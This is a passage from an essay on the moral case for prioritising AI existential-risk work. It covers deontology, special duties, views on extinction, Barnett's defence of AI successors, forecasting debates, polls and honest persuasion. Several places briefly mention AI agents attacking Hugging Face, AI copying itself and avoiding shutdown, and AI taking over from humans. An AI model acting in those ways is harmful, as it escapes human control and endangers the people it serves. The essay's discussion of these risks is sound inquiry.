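Staying at home also leads to deaths and rescues, but these roughly cancel out, and the person who stays merely allows them. Getting groceries can't justify causing deaths by going out, and neither could saving a child on the way. It seems to follow that people should do as little as possible.

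MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd. They suggest that deontologists who want to keep both principles should devote themselves to the far future, for instance by trying to prevent extinction. The expected benefits might then be large enough to outweigh the unforeseeable harms. But almost everything else would still be impermissible, and "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". Deontologists who accepted this could no longer object that consequentialism demands too much.

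This escape probably doesn't work. Preventing extinction allows vast numbers of people to live, and many of them will harm others. If harms count for more than benefits, preventing extinction may be as hard to justify as the shopping trip. But if future people will do enough good to outweigh the harm, even with harm counting for more, the shopping trip might be permissible after all.

Sitting still may also count as doing harm rather than merely allowing it. If someone falls on another person in an earthquake and suffocates them by refusing to move, that looks like killing. MacAskill and Mogensen are not sure what makes this case special, but they think inaction normally counts as allowing harm.

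Another response is to ignore harms caused through long and unpredictable chains of events. They object with the example of a magician's box that has millions of hidden mechanisms and a button that will somehow cause the death of a person in the front row. Whoever presses the button kills that person, however obscure the mechanism. But the case is less like shopping than it seems, because the person pressing the button knows who will die.

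The doctrine of double effect offers another way out, which Richard Yetter Chappell discusses in a blog post, *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021). On this view, the strictest rules cover only harm that people intend or use as a means. Shoppers may carry on shopping because they don't intend any deaths, but the strictest rules wouldn't cover AI companies either, since they don't intend extinction. A foreseen side effect can still make an act wrong if it outweighs the expected benefits. The case against the companies would then depend on weighing good and bad consequences, which the appeal to consent was meant to avoid.

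In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) defends a reply that better fits the complaint about AI. She argues that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm beforehand. A shopping trip is as likely to prevent any particular person's death as to cause it, so on her view, causing a death by going shopping is no worse than allowing one.

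MacAskill and Mogensen object to replies of this kind with the example of a computer-controlled ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever this would save more patients. Everyone in the town might be safer with the ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to buy it. This is a real problem for Unruh, though using a machine programmed to drive at people is very different from driving to buy milk.

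Releasing a dangerous AI system increases people's risk, so on Unruh's view the rule against doing harm applies in full. The exception would be a system that prevented so much disease that everyone became less likely to die, even after allowing for the chance of catastrophe. Its developers could then say they had made nobody's prospects worse, but they would still have decided for eight billion people without asking them.

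## Duties to those near to us and to humanity as a whole

Most people think parents should feed their own children before giving to charity, even if the charity would do more good with the money. Common-sense morality includes many such judgements, and they count against putting any single cause first, whether AI safety or malaria. But the same loyalties can be a reason to care about extinction. Parents want their children to grow old, and many people would see the end of humanity as a loss in itself, on top of all the deaths.

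### What comes before any cause

According to common-sense morality, people have special duties to their family and friends, and usually to their fellow citizens. They also have to make up for harm they have done. A driver who wrecks a neighbour's fence can't refuse to pay because the money would do more good elsewhere. Likewise, an AI company whose product ruined someone's reputation would owe that person compensation before it gave anything to safety research.

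People may also pursue their own projects. A cellist may spend years practising even if she could earn far more as a banker and give the difference away. Philosophers call this kind of permission a prerogative. Duties to help strangers are real but limited, so people may stop giving long before they have given all they could.

Duties to those near to us mainly limit how much money goes to good causes, rather than which cause should get it. Suppose a nurse takes home $50,000 a year, spends $47,000 on her family, her debts and herself, and gives away $3,000. She could accept that AI safety should come first when she gives away the $3,000, but deny that she owes it any of the rest. If she feels she owes something to the hospice that looked after her father, part of the $3,000 may go there instead.

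Some philosophers think people are also permitted to favour their contemporaries over people in the far future. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this would discount future lives enough to defeat their argument. Even on their restricted estimate, spending $1 billion on AI safety saves a billion lives, while spending it on mosquito nets saves 250,000. The nets would do more good only if a future life counted for less than one four-thousandth of a present one.

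### Whether high stakes override personal permissions

Greaves and MacAskill reply to common-sense morality with their stakes-sensitivity argument. They argue that people ought to choose one of the best options when a great deal is at stake, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, and any personal permission to do otherwise is comparatively minor. They think the most important decisions people face today meet all these conditions. The principle is modest because it is compatible with the view that people may always save their own child, or must never torture anyone, whatever the stakes.

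The principle is most convincing when applied to money that someone has already decided to give away. Sending $3,000 to one charity instead of another requires no further sacrifice from the nurse, so she can hardly object that she has a right to live her own life. The principle is less convincing when someone would have to leave a career they love or move away from a sick parent, because those sacrifices are not minor.

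In wartime, people accept that they must give up luxuries and plans, which suggests that permissions shrink in an emergency. In *Longtermism*, Wygnanski, a Catholic priest, doubts that this comparison carries over to the distant future, because he thinks people make sacrifices mainly out of emotional ties, solidarity and empathy. Campaigners against slavery could point to visible suffering, but nobody can see harm centuries ahead. This helps explain why so few people act on longtermist arguments, but a duty can exist even if people find it hard to feel. His doubt is also less relevant to an AI catastrophe that might happen within the lifetime of today's children.

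### Mogensen's case against a duty

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues against an earlier and broader version of the principle, in which almost any prohibition or permission is overridden once the stakes are high enough. His first counterexample is Scanlon's case of Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match. Many people think a rescuer must free Jones even if this interrupts the broadcast, however many viewers would lose their enjoyment of the match.

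A defender might say that freeing Jones is the better outcome. Mogensen answers with a chain of comparisons. It would be better to spare a large group of people a pain slightly milder than Jones's than to spare Jones, and better still to spare a much larger group something milder again. After enough steps, the alternative is to spare millions of football fans an annoyance. If each outcome is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first, so leaving Jones in agony to spare the fans is the better outcome. But Mogensen argues that duties don't have to follow such chains, so the rescuer can still have a duty to free him.

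This example may still count against the narrower principle, because a rescuer who frees Jones is neither obeying a prohibition nor using a personal permission. Still, Mogensen does not think the choice between present and future depends on such cases. Unlike Curran, he finds it extremely implausible that saving one identified patient should take priority over a vaccine that would save millions of unidentified people.

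Mogensen's main argument concerns a woman called Hiroko, who wants a child. If she conceives now, the child will be born blind, but if she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be able to see. Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life go somewhat less well and agrees that it would be better to wait, but he doubts that she has a duty to do so.

He asks what Hiroko could do if she had only two options. She would be free to have the blind child if the alternative were no child, and free to have no child if the alternative were the sighted child. Anyone who says she may not choose the blind child over the sighted one needs to explain why. They can't say that childlessness would be too great a sacrifice, because we can suppose that she would be equally happy without children. They also can't just say that the sighted child's life would be better, since a happy child is arguably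 also better than no child, and she has no duty to have one.

Decisions that improve the distant future also change who lives in it. If Hiroko has no duty to wait, it seems nobody has a duty to replace one set of future people with a happier set. Mogensen argues that higher stakes don't restore the duty, because if Hiroko may make her choice once, she may make it any number of times, and the lost value can add up to any amount.

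To explain how so much value could fail to create a duty, Mogensen uses the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that justify and reasons that require. You may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch so that you can attempt a very dangerous rescue. You may also stay home and play video games instead of attempting the rescue. But you may not break the promise so that you can play video games. The chance to save a life at great risk to yourself can justify breaking a promise, even though it doesn't require you to give up video games. Mogensen suggests that the happiness of people who would not otherwise exist can likewise justify acts but never require them. A couple may therefore have a happy child despite the burden on others, but they never have to. He adds that we do have a duty not to create lives that would be miserable.

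Mogensen's paper is about making the future better rather than longer, but his suggestion applies equally to extinction. It would mean that the 10¹⁴ people who might live if humanity survives could not give anyone a duty to ensure its survival. The eight billion people alive now still could, and so could the prospect of an AI system that filled the future with suffering.

The suggestion may also trouble defenders of ordinary loyalties. If the power to justify grows with the number of happy lives, a woman who has promised to pay for her brother's operation may be free to break the promise and fund AI safety instead, though nothing requires her to.

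### Unruh's limited duty to help

Charlotte Unruh rejects the stakes-sensitivity argument more directly in *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best* (2025). Greaves and MacAskill treat permissions to do less good as exceptions to a general duty to do good, but Unruh denies that this general duty exists. She holds that people must help others often enough but may choose whom they help and how. A donor who supports a music school instead of AI safety therefore doesn't need an excuse, even if supporting AI safety would do more good at no extra cost.

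An online reply, *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, describes someone whose finger is resting on a button that will send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger. It would be indecent to refuse to press it because one's chosen cause is music. Suppose there is also a second button, which supports the arts, and only the first button pressed will work. Some people might now think it permissible to choose the arts. But that choice would be indecent if the other button would prevent a genocide.

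The button example is an effective objection to the view that people are completely free to ignore those outside their chosen cause. But pressing the button is certain to save someone, and Unruh could accept a duty of rescue in such cases while still letting people choose where to give. Few donations to AI safety are like pressing the button, because each is very unlikely to save anyone.

Another argument in the reply is that good people want to act well, not just do their duty. Even if no one has to choose the better option, a conscientious donor would want to know which it is. Unruh answers that if sacrifices for present and future people both go beyond duty, it is unclear what difference the higher stakes make. But the stakes matter to a donor who wants a ranking, because they help determine which gift does more good. Unruh's argument therefore counts against calling AI safety work a duty,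 but leaves open whether it should rank first.

The discussion below the reply raises a different difficulty for Mogensen's view. It seems incoherent to think you ought to do something and hope that you fail. Yet if leaving Jones in agony is the better outcome, perhaps the rescuer should hope that the door to the transmitter room is locked. Hardly anyone would hope for that, which suggests that people don't believe leaving him in agony is the better outcome.

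In *On our special relationship with future generations*, Unruh contrasts future generations with strangers in a distant galaxy. She thinks we have special responsibilities to future generations because we bring them into existence. That is a good reason not to leave them a ruined climate or a society run by hostile machines. It is a less obvious reason to prevent extinction, because if humanity went extinct, there would be no future generations for us to have failed.

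### Citizens and children

A government that puts its own citizens first may have more reason to fund AI safety than a donor who cares about everyone equally. Suppose $1 billion lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by 1 in 40,000. Worldwide, this saves as many lives as the best health charities would. For the United States, with about 340 million people, it saves

340,000,000 / 40,000 = 8,500 lives,

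at about $118,000 each. Mosquito nets would save 200,000 people for the same money, but almost none of them would be American. A government that counted only its own citizens would therefore choose AI safety, and US agencies routinely value a life at millions of dollars.

The result is very different for a parent who gives $5,000 at the same rate. The donation lowers each child's risk by 1 in 8 billion, and new tyres for the family car would probably protect the children better. Love for one's children is a weak reason to donate, though it is a strong reason to want governments to deal with AI risk, and perhaps to vote accordingly.

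### Whether the end of humanity is a further loss

The loyalty discussed so far is to the people an AI catastrophe would kill. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity afterwards is also bad. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without humans, though most condemn killing people to bring this about.

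To separate these views, Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, using good arguments and no coercion. Humanity dies out over 120 years. Someone with an equivalence view would see nothing bad in this, while someone with a further-loss view would consider it a tragedy. If the superintelligence killed everyone instead, both would be horrified, but only someone with a further-loss view would agree with Parfit that this was far worse than killing 99% of people.

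Torres leans towards an equivalence view but still wants strong efforts to prevent extinction, because so many people would suffer and die. Extinction might also be worse than other disasters for those who experience it, because they could not comfort each other, as people often do, by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

Most longtermists hold a further-loss view because they add up the welfare of future people, but other reasons for holding it require no such sum. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, thinks valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. If humanity disappeared, so would singing, friendship, jokes and acts of kindness. Many present projects also depend on later generations. A scientist may spend her life on a disease she expects her successors to cure, and much of this work would seem pointless if she knew everyone would die soon after her.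 Scheffler predicts that many people who learned of imminent extinction would become despondent and detached from what had given their lives value. His argument should therefore interest people who care only about those now alive.

The philosopher Johann Frick argued in 2017 that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, much as people want to preserve a species or a language. Preserving tigers doesn't mean breeding as many as possible, and Frick's view likewise doesn't favour a vast human population over a modest one. Mogensen notes that a reason of this kind might justify letting humanity continue even though some future people will have lives full of suffering.

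Hans Jonas thought human extinction would be a moral loss. According to Torres, Jonas regarded humans as the only known creatures that can take responsibility for what they do, so without them the physical world would contain no morality. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, that people must not act in ways that destroy "the future possibility of such life".

The political philosopher Michael Sandel appeals to membership of a community. According to a contributor to the online discussion *Existential risk for non-consequentialists*, Sandel thinks that the chain of generations and its scientific, artistic and religious traditions are worth more than what they add to individual lives. People who have inherited a tradition may then owe it some loyalty. Kaczmarek and Beard make a related argument, that those who benefit from the sacrifices of earlier people have a duty to get as much value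 from those sacrifices as possible, and that letting humanity die out would violate that duty. Finneron-Burns objects that a sacrifice can become more worthwhile without anyone having a duty to make it so. She adds that the argument depends on the claim that people benefit from being brought into existence, which is one of the points in dispute.

### How much priority these reasons give

A reason to prevent extinction can be genuine and still be outweighed by other reasons. Another contributor to *Existential risk for non-consequentialists* suspects that most reasons of this kind are no weightier than everyday ones. This is plausible for reasons that come from particular attachments. A woman who loves choral music has some reason to want people to still be singing in a thousand years, but she has at least as much reason to keep her own choir from closing. Loyalty to a tradition may also lead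 people to protect their own language or religion before they think about humanity.

Frick's reason is less parochial, but its weight is uncertain. People spend money to save endangered languages, though few would let thousands of children die to save one. Humanity is surely worth more than a language, but we can't work out how much more from this comparison.

Suppose a donor judges that the end of humanity would be as bad as another eight billion deaths. An AI catastrophe would then be twice as bad as the deaths alone, and $1 billion of AI safety work would match the best health charities if it lowered the risk by 1 in 80,000, rather than the 1 in 40,000 required when only the deaths count. If the donor thought this further loss was ten times as bad as the deaths, 1 in 440,000 would be enough. Either judgement could decide a close comparison, but both give the end of humanity far less weight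 than counting 10¹⁴ future lives, which would lower the required reduction to 1 in 500 million.

Jonas's imperative is stricter, because it forbids certain acts instead of adding one more reason to weigh. But like the rule against endangering others, it applies mainly to AI developers and governments, needs some threshold of risk, and does not require a donor to choose safety research over mosquito nets.

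### Loyalty to humans over AI successors

Barnett thinks the usual case for delaying AI already relies mostly on loyalty to humanity. Supporters of delay often say that a catastrophe would destroy the whole future, whereas a delay would only postpone it. But if AI successors built a civilisation, as Barnett expects, the future would not be empty. Unless the successors' lives would be worth less than human ones, the usual case seems to depend on a preference for the human species rather than on impartial concern for welfare.

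Barnett compares the preference for human survival to the attitude of a nationalist who cares more about the nation's survival than about the people living in it. He also points out that each generation dies and leaves the world to others anyway. He then asks people to imagine two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another 100 wonderful years and dies painlessly, and then sentient aliens take over the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in agony, and new humans replace them. Barnett expects most people to prefer the first, and he is probably right. But this shows only that people care more about avoiding terrible suffering and early death than about the survival of the species. They might still prefer human successors if their own lives would go equally well either way.

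Critics reply that nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious, or whether they would value anything that people value. Barnett answers that, given this uncertainty, an AI civilisation might also turn out better than a human one. That is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that the successors' lives would be worthless, but it doesn't show that their lives would be as good as ours.

Another reply is that children usually share much of their parents' outlook, while a hostile AI system might share almost none of humanity's. Barnett points out that AI systems learn from human writing, so they may not be as alien as people fear. A third reply is that loyalty to humanity is justified, because people have obligations to their ancestors and descendants, and no generation has the right to give away its descendants' place in the world. Barnett grants that this view is consistent and objects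 only to calling it utilitarian.

How much a takeover would destroy depends on which further loss matters. Capable successors might finish our science, and if they could take responsibility for their actions, they might even preserve what Jonas wanted to protect. They would be much less likely to carry on our family celebrations or religious traditions. But people who rely on loyalty to these things can't also claim the overwhelming weight of 10¹⁴ lives unless they add up the welfare of future humans, give that of AI successors little or no weight, and explain why the difference between humans and AIs matters so much.

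### What people think about extinction

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's idea on the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Their 2,507 participants came from the British public, the American public and British universities. In the main experiments, participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most ranked extinction as the worst outcome. But when asked which difference was greater, only about 23% of the British public sample in the basic version chose the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying.

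This is what we would expect if people count deaths, since the first 80% of deaths is four times as many as the last 20%. Other versions of the question made the deaths less prominent. Nearly half of participants thought extinction was uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The share also rose when the researchers reminded people of the long-term consequences. In a version where survival would lead to a future much better than the present, a large majority thought so.

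Many people therefore seem to start with something close to an equivalence view, but recognise a further loss once they stop thinking mainly about the victims. The experiments don't show how much people would give up to prevent that loss, since people can say that one difference is greater than another without giving anything up. They also don't settle whether people would mourn the human species itself or the good future it might have had.

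## What makes the case persuasive, and to whom

When Schubert and his colleagues reminded people of the long-term consequences of extinction, more of them judged it uniquely bad. That doesn't show that their judgment was right. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whether or not it convinces anyone. Before a government restricts what people may do, it arguably also owes them reasons they could accept, and an argument can be sound, or popular, without providing any.

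### Reasons a government can give

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not restrict its citizens because of a disputed belief that some of them could reasonably refuse to share. Philosophers call this standard public justification, and John Rawls is its best-known defender. For example, a government may not ban pork because one religion forbids it, since citizens of other faiths have no reason to accept the premise. But it may close a restaurant that poisons its customers, because everyone can accept the reason. Scanlon's test is different because it concerns what people stand to lose under a principle rather than the beliefs behind a law.

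Narayanan and Kapoor treat estimates of AI risk much like the religious premise, as something a reasonable person can reject, because they think nobody has a sound method for producing them. They especially worry about burdensome policies that affect some people much more than others. If a government restricted the open release of AI models, for example, it would have to explain to the people and companies who benefit from those models why they should give them up for a speculative danger. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

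One reader replied that such policies should also do some good if the risk is high. The reader added that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI would increase it.

The standard works best when government inaction imposes nothing on anyone. A government that lets a company release a dangerous system respects the company's freedom but exposes everyone else to the danger, and reasonable people can also reject the belief that the system is safe. A defender of the standard can answer that a state is more responsible for what it forces on people than for what it lets them do to one another. But governments already require drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, without first reaching agreement with the companies on how likely it is to kill people.

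Some AI laws could pass the same test. People who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and people who put it at 20% can agree that developers should know what their systems can do, which is a reason for independent testing. A ban on more capable models is harder to justify to everyone, especially if the reason is the value of 10¹⁴ future lives. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument does better because it appeals to what citizens would pay for their own safety, but it still depends on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

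### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American interview show, said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions. They sorted the premises behind each one into present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, and filled in premises the guests had left unspoken. Two people checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

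Existential risk was the subject of 209 conclusions, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and her colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, then removed 40 pairs in which both came from the same person:

87 × 106 − 40 = 9,182 pairs.

In 82% of these pairs, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. The models then identified root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences. On existential risk, about 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values.

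The disagreement between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures appearing along the way, as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine, and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

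These results probably understate moral disagreement about the priority claim. Guests left 42.5% of their value premises unspoken, a higher share than for any other type of premise. The models had to infer these, and the obvious inference for both sides is that extinction would be terrible. Interviews about whether AI will kill everyone also give guests little reason to say whether unborn people count, or whether many small moral claims can outweigh a large one. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether a donor should fund AI safety or mosquito nets.

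Koçak and colleagues reply that their method does find moral disagreement where it exists. In the debate about relationships, about a third of the disagreements were over values. They add that a long, structured debate between experts, which gave unstated values more chance to come out, led to the same conclusion. But that debate was also about how likely a catastrophe is, so it is weak evidence about what people think should come first.

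### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this debate in April and May 2023. Over eight weeks, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI read, made forecasts and talked to one another. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, and a peer-reviewed account followed in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The table gives the median for each group.

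| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

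Eight weeks of argument barely narrowed the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics. The concerned group's estimate fell slightly, but the sceptics' arguments had little to do with it. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant field, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also started from different views of history. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, since each group could summarise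 the other's arguments well, and neither does doubt about whether powerful AI is coming.

The participants looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see AI do something dangerous. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closer to the evidence they wanted than any argument is, though it doesn't show that an AI system can escape human control for good. The concerned group cared more about the progress of alignment research, so evidence that persuaded one side would often fail to persuade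 the other.

Another very informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence, though some may defer to those they respect. Either way, a sceptic who changes their mind may persuade more of their fellow sceptics than a better argument from the other side would.

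The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so their estimates are further apart than those of typical experts would be. Some also agreed more about what to do than about how likely the danger is. One participant saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were far too high. A government could act on that agreement without deciding whose estimate is right. But a donor who counts only present lives would have to decide, because work that removes a given share of the danger does about 170 times as much good if the risk is 20% as it does if the risk is 0.12%.

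### Testing arguments on the public

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

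One of the eleven arguments, a dummy, was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. People's ratings of an argument are therefore a poor guide to whether it changed their minds.

The least effective argument was one that campaigners use all the time, that experts take the risk seriously. One commenter suggested that it may have reassured participants, because it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction as an example of what experts believe, while participants had started with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, and they did better than those about a new and hostile kind of mind. There were only about 45 people per argument, so these rankings could easily change in a larger test.

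In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates and seven raised them. A speaker who presents one side may therefore persuade an audience only until it hears the other.

The Harvard event on AI risk in March 2026 produced a larger shift. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from a moderator and questions from the audience. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 people answered the same questions before and after, and their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

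Soares also co-wrote the study, and most people who attend such a talk are already interested. Still, newcomers are plausibly the easiest to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to study them.

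People can believe that a risk is high without doing anything about it. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and came last or second to last in most groups.

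This method compares messages with one another, so it can't show that warnings of extinction have no effect. It also measures what people say would move them. In focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs but rarely saw this as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning message might therefore produce fewer petitions than its score suggests.

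### Worry and priority in the polls

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults the same month, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

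Public concern about AI existential risk doesn't show that people put it first, since they can call any number of problems serious when they don't have to choose. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten Americans think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

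Surveys that make people choose between concerns give a different impression. In June 2025, Trippenbach's organisation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI has been in the news much more since then, so it may now rank higher. Experts don't agree on a single danger. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel which three of 24 AI risks worried them most for the years to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

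The public does agree about some policies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. This majority doesn't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, because others could still reasonably reject what most people believe. But it suggests that a government could justify safety standards with reasons that people with very different fears would accept.

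### Which premise to ask for

The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda advises leaving out longtermism when introducing newcomers to existential risk. He thinks it is enough to believe either that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or that pandemics and biological weapons have at least a 0.1% chance. Each additional premise is another claim that listeners may reject. If 60% of listeners accept each premise independently of the others, an argument with two premises convinces 36% of them and one with three convinces 22%.

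Commenters objected that a large risk is not enough without a plan to reduce it. They added that campaigners against factory farming also think their problem is important and neglected. Nanda grants that someone could accept his claims and still reasonably consider poverty or climate change a bigger problem. His short argument therefore supports working on AI safety better than it supports putting it first. If the risk is 1%, $1 billion would have to reduce it by one part in 400 to save as many present lives as the best health charities could with the same money. Someone who doubts that this is possible may need to count future generations to justify putting AI safety first.

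| Pitch | What the listener has to accept | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Future generations | People who may never exist count, and humanity will later become much safer | Whether anyone has a duty to act on this |
| Present lives | The risk is around 1% or more, and work can lower it | Whether other causes save more lives |
| Consent | Nobody may impose a serious risk on people who haven't agreed to it | Where a donor should give |
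| Precaution | Some outcomes are bad enough to guard against without knowing how likely they are | What to do if caution is dangerous too |

Someone who refuses to assign probabilities will reject any figure, including Nanda's 1%. A precautionary argument suits this listener better, especially if it includes examples of AI systems that have already done something dangerous. It can justify safety tests and a way to shut systems down, but without any probability the listener still can't compare the value of AI safety work with that of mosquito nets.

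The argument from consent is the natural one to offer a deontologist. Many listeners already distrust the people who would be taking the risk on their behalf. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A deontologist who accepts the argument will want companies to stop taking the risk, but may still donate to a hospital rather than to work on AI risk.

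Common-sense moralists are likely to respond to the danger to their own children and fellow citizens. They will probably think it reasonable to demand that the government protect their families, but excessive to ask them to change careers themselves.

These matches follow from what each view holds, but the experiments didn't test them. AI Impacts varied the reasons for thinking AI dangerous, and Trippenbach and his colleagues mainly varied the type of harm. Neither compared an appeal to consent with an appeal to future generations. People don't always respond to the argument that best fits their principles.

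Claiming that AI should come first may also put listeners off. The 2023 CAIS statement put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that such comparisons might provoke a backlash from people who care more about the other threats or find the comparison hard to believe, though its data don't clearly show this. Ranking AI above every other cause risks the same reaction from people who already support another.

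### Whether tailoring an argument is honest

Nanda can honestly use the argument from present lives because he believes it. He doubts the moral theory behind most longtermism and gives more weight to people now alive. A longtermist can also use the argument honestly, without listing every other reason, if they think the danger to present lives justifies safety work. Similarly, a doctor worried about a smoker's lungs may mention the price of cigarettes, because the price is also a good reason to stop.

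The situation is different if the speaker thinks the argument is bad. Suppose a consequentialist tells an audience of deontologists that no company may endanger people without their consent, but privately believes a company may do so whenever the expected benefits are large enough. Rawls allowed people to argue from premises they don't share, provided they are open about it. The consequentialist could honestly say, "You believe nobody may gamble with other people's lives, so you should oppose this."

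Campaigners who keep quiet about their own reasons can also mislead supporters if those reasons favour a different policy from the reasons they give in public. Someone who counts future generations will accept a delay to AI for a far smaller cut in risk than someone who counts only people alive now. So a person who joined a campaign to protect people alive now could end up supporting a pause that does more harm than good by their own standards. If the organisers knew this and kept quiet, that person would have good reason to feel deceived.

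The advice from Trippenbach and colleagues carries a similar danger. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them and others in AI safety to act, yet they recommend that campaigns talk about jobs and children, in the hope of creating public demand for measures against AI risks more generally. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. If he signed a petition about jobs and the resulting law required only tests for dangerous capabilities, a self-driving truck could still replace him.

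The campaign would treat him fairly if it also pressed for help for workers, or if the petition made clear what else its organisers wanted. Being open might do them little damage, since Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Being caught hiding a motive could be much more damaging, since 26% of Americans in the Politico poll already thought that AI leaders' warnings about the end of humanity were marketing.

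Officials are less free than campaigners to choose which reasons they give. If a government restricted AI for the sake of future generations but told the public that it was protecting jobs, citizens could not judge its real reason.

Nanda acknowledges that even from an honest short argument, people may learn that AI risk deserves their effort without learning how to compare causes, and then fail to notice when another problem becomes more important.
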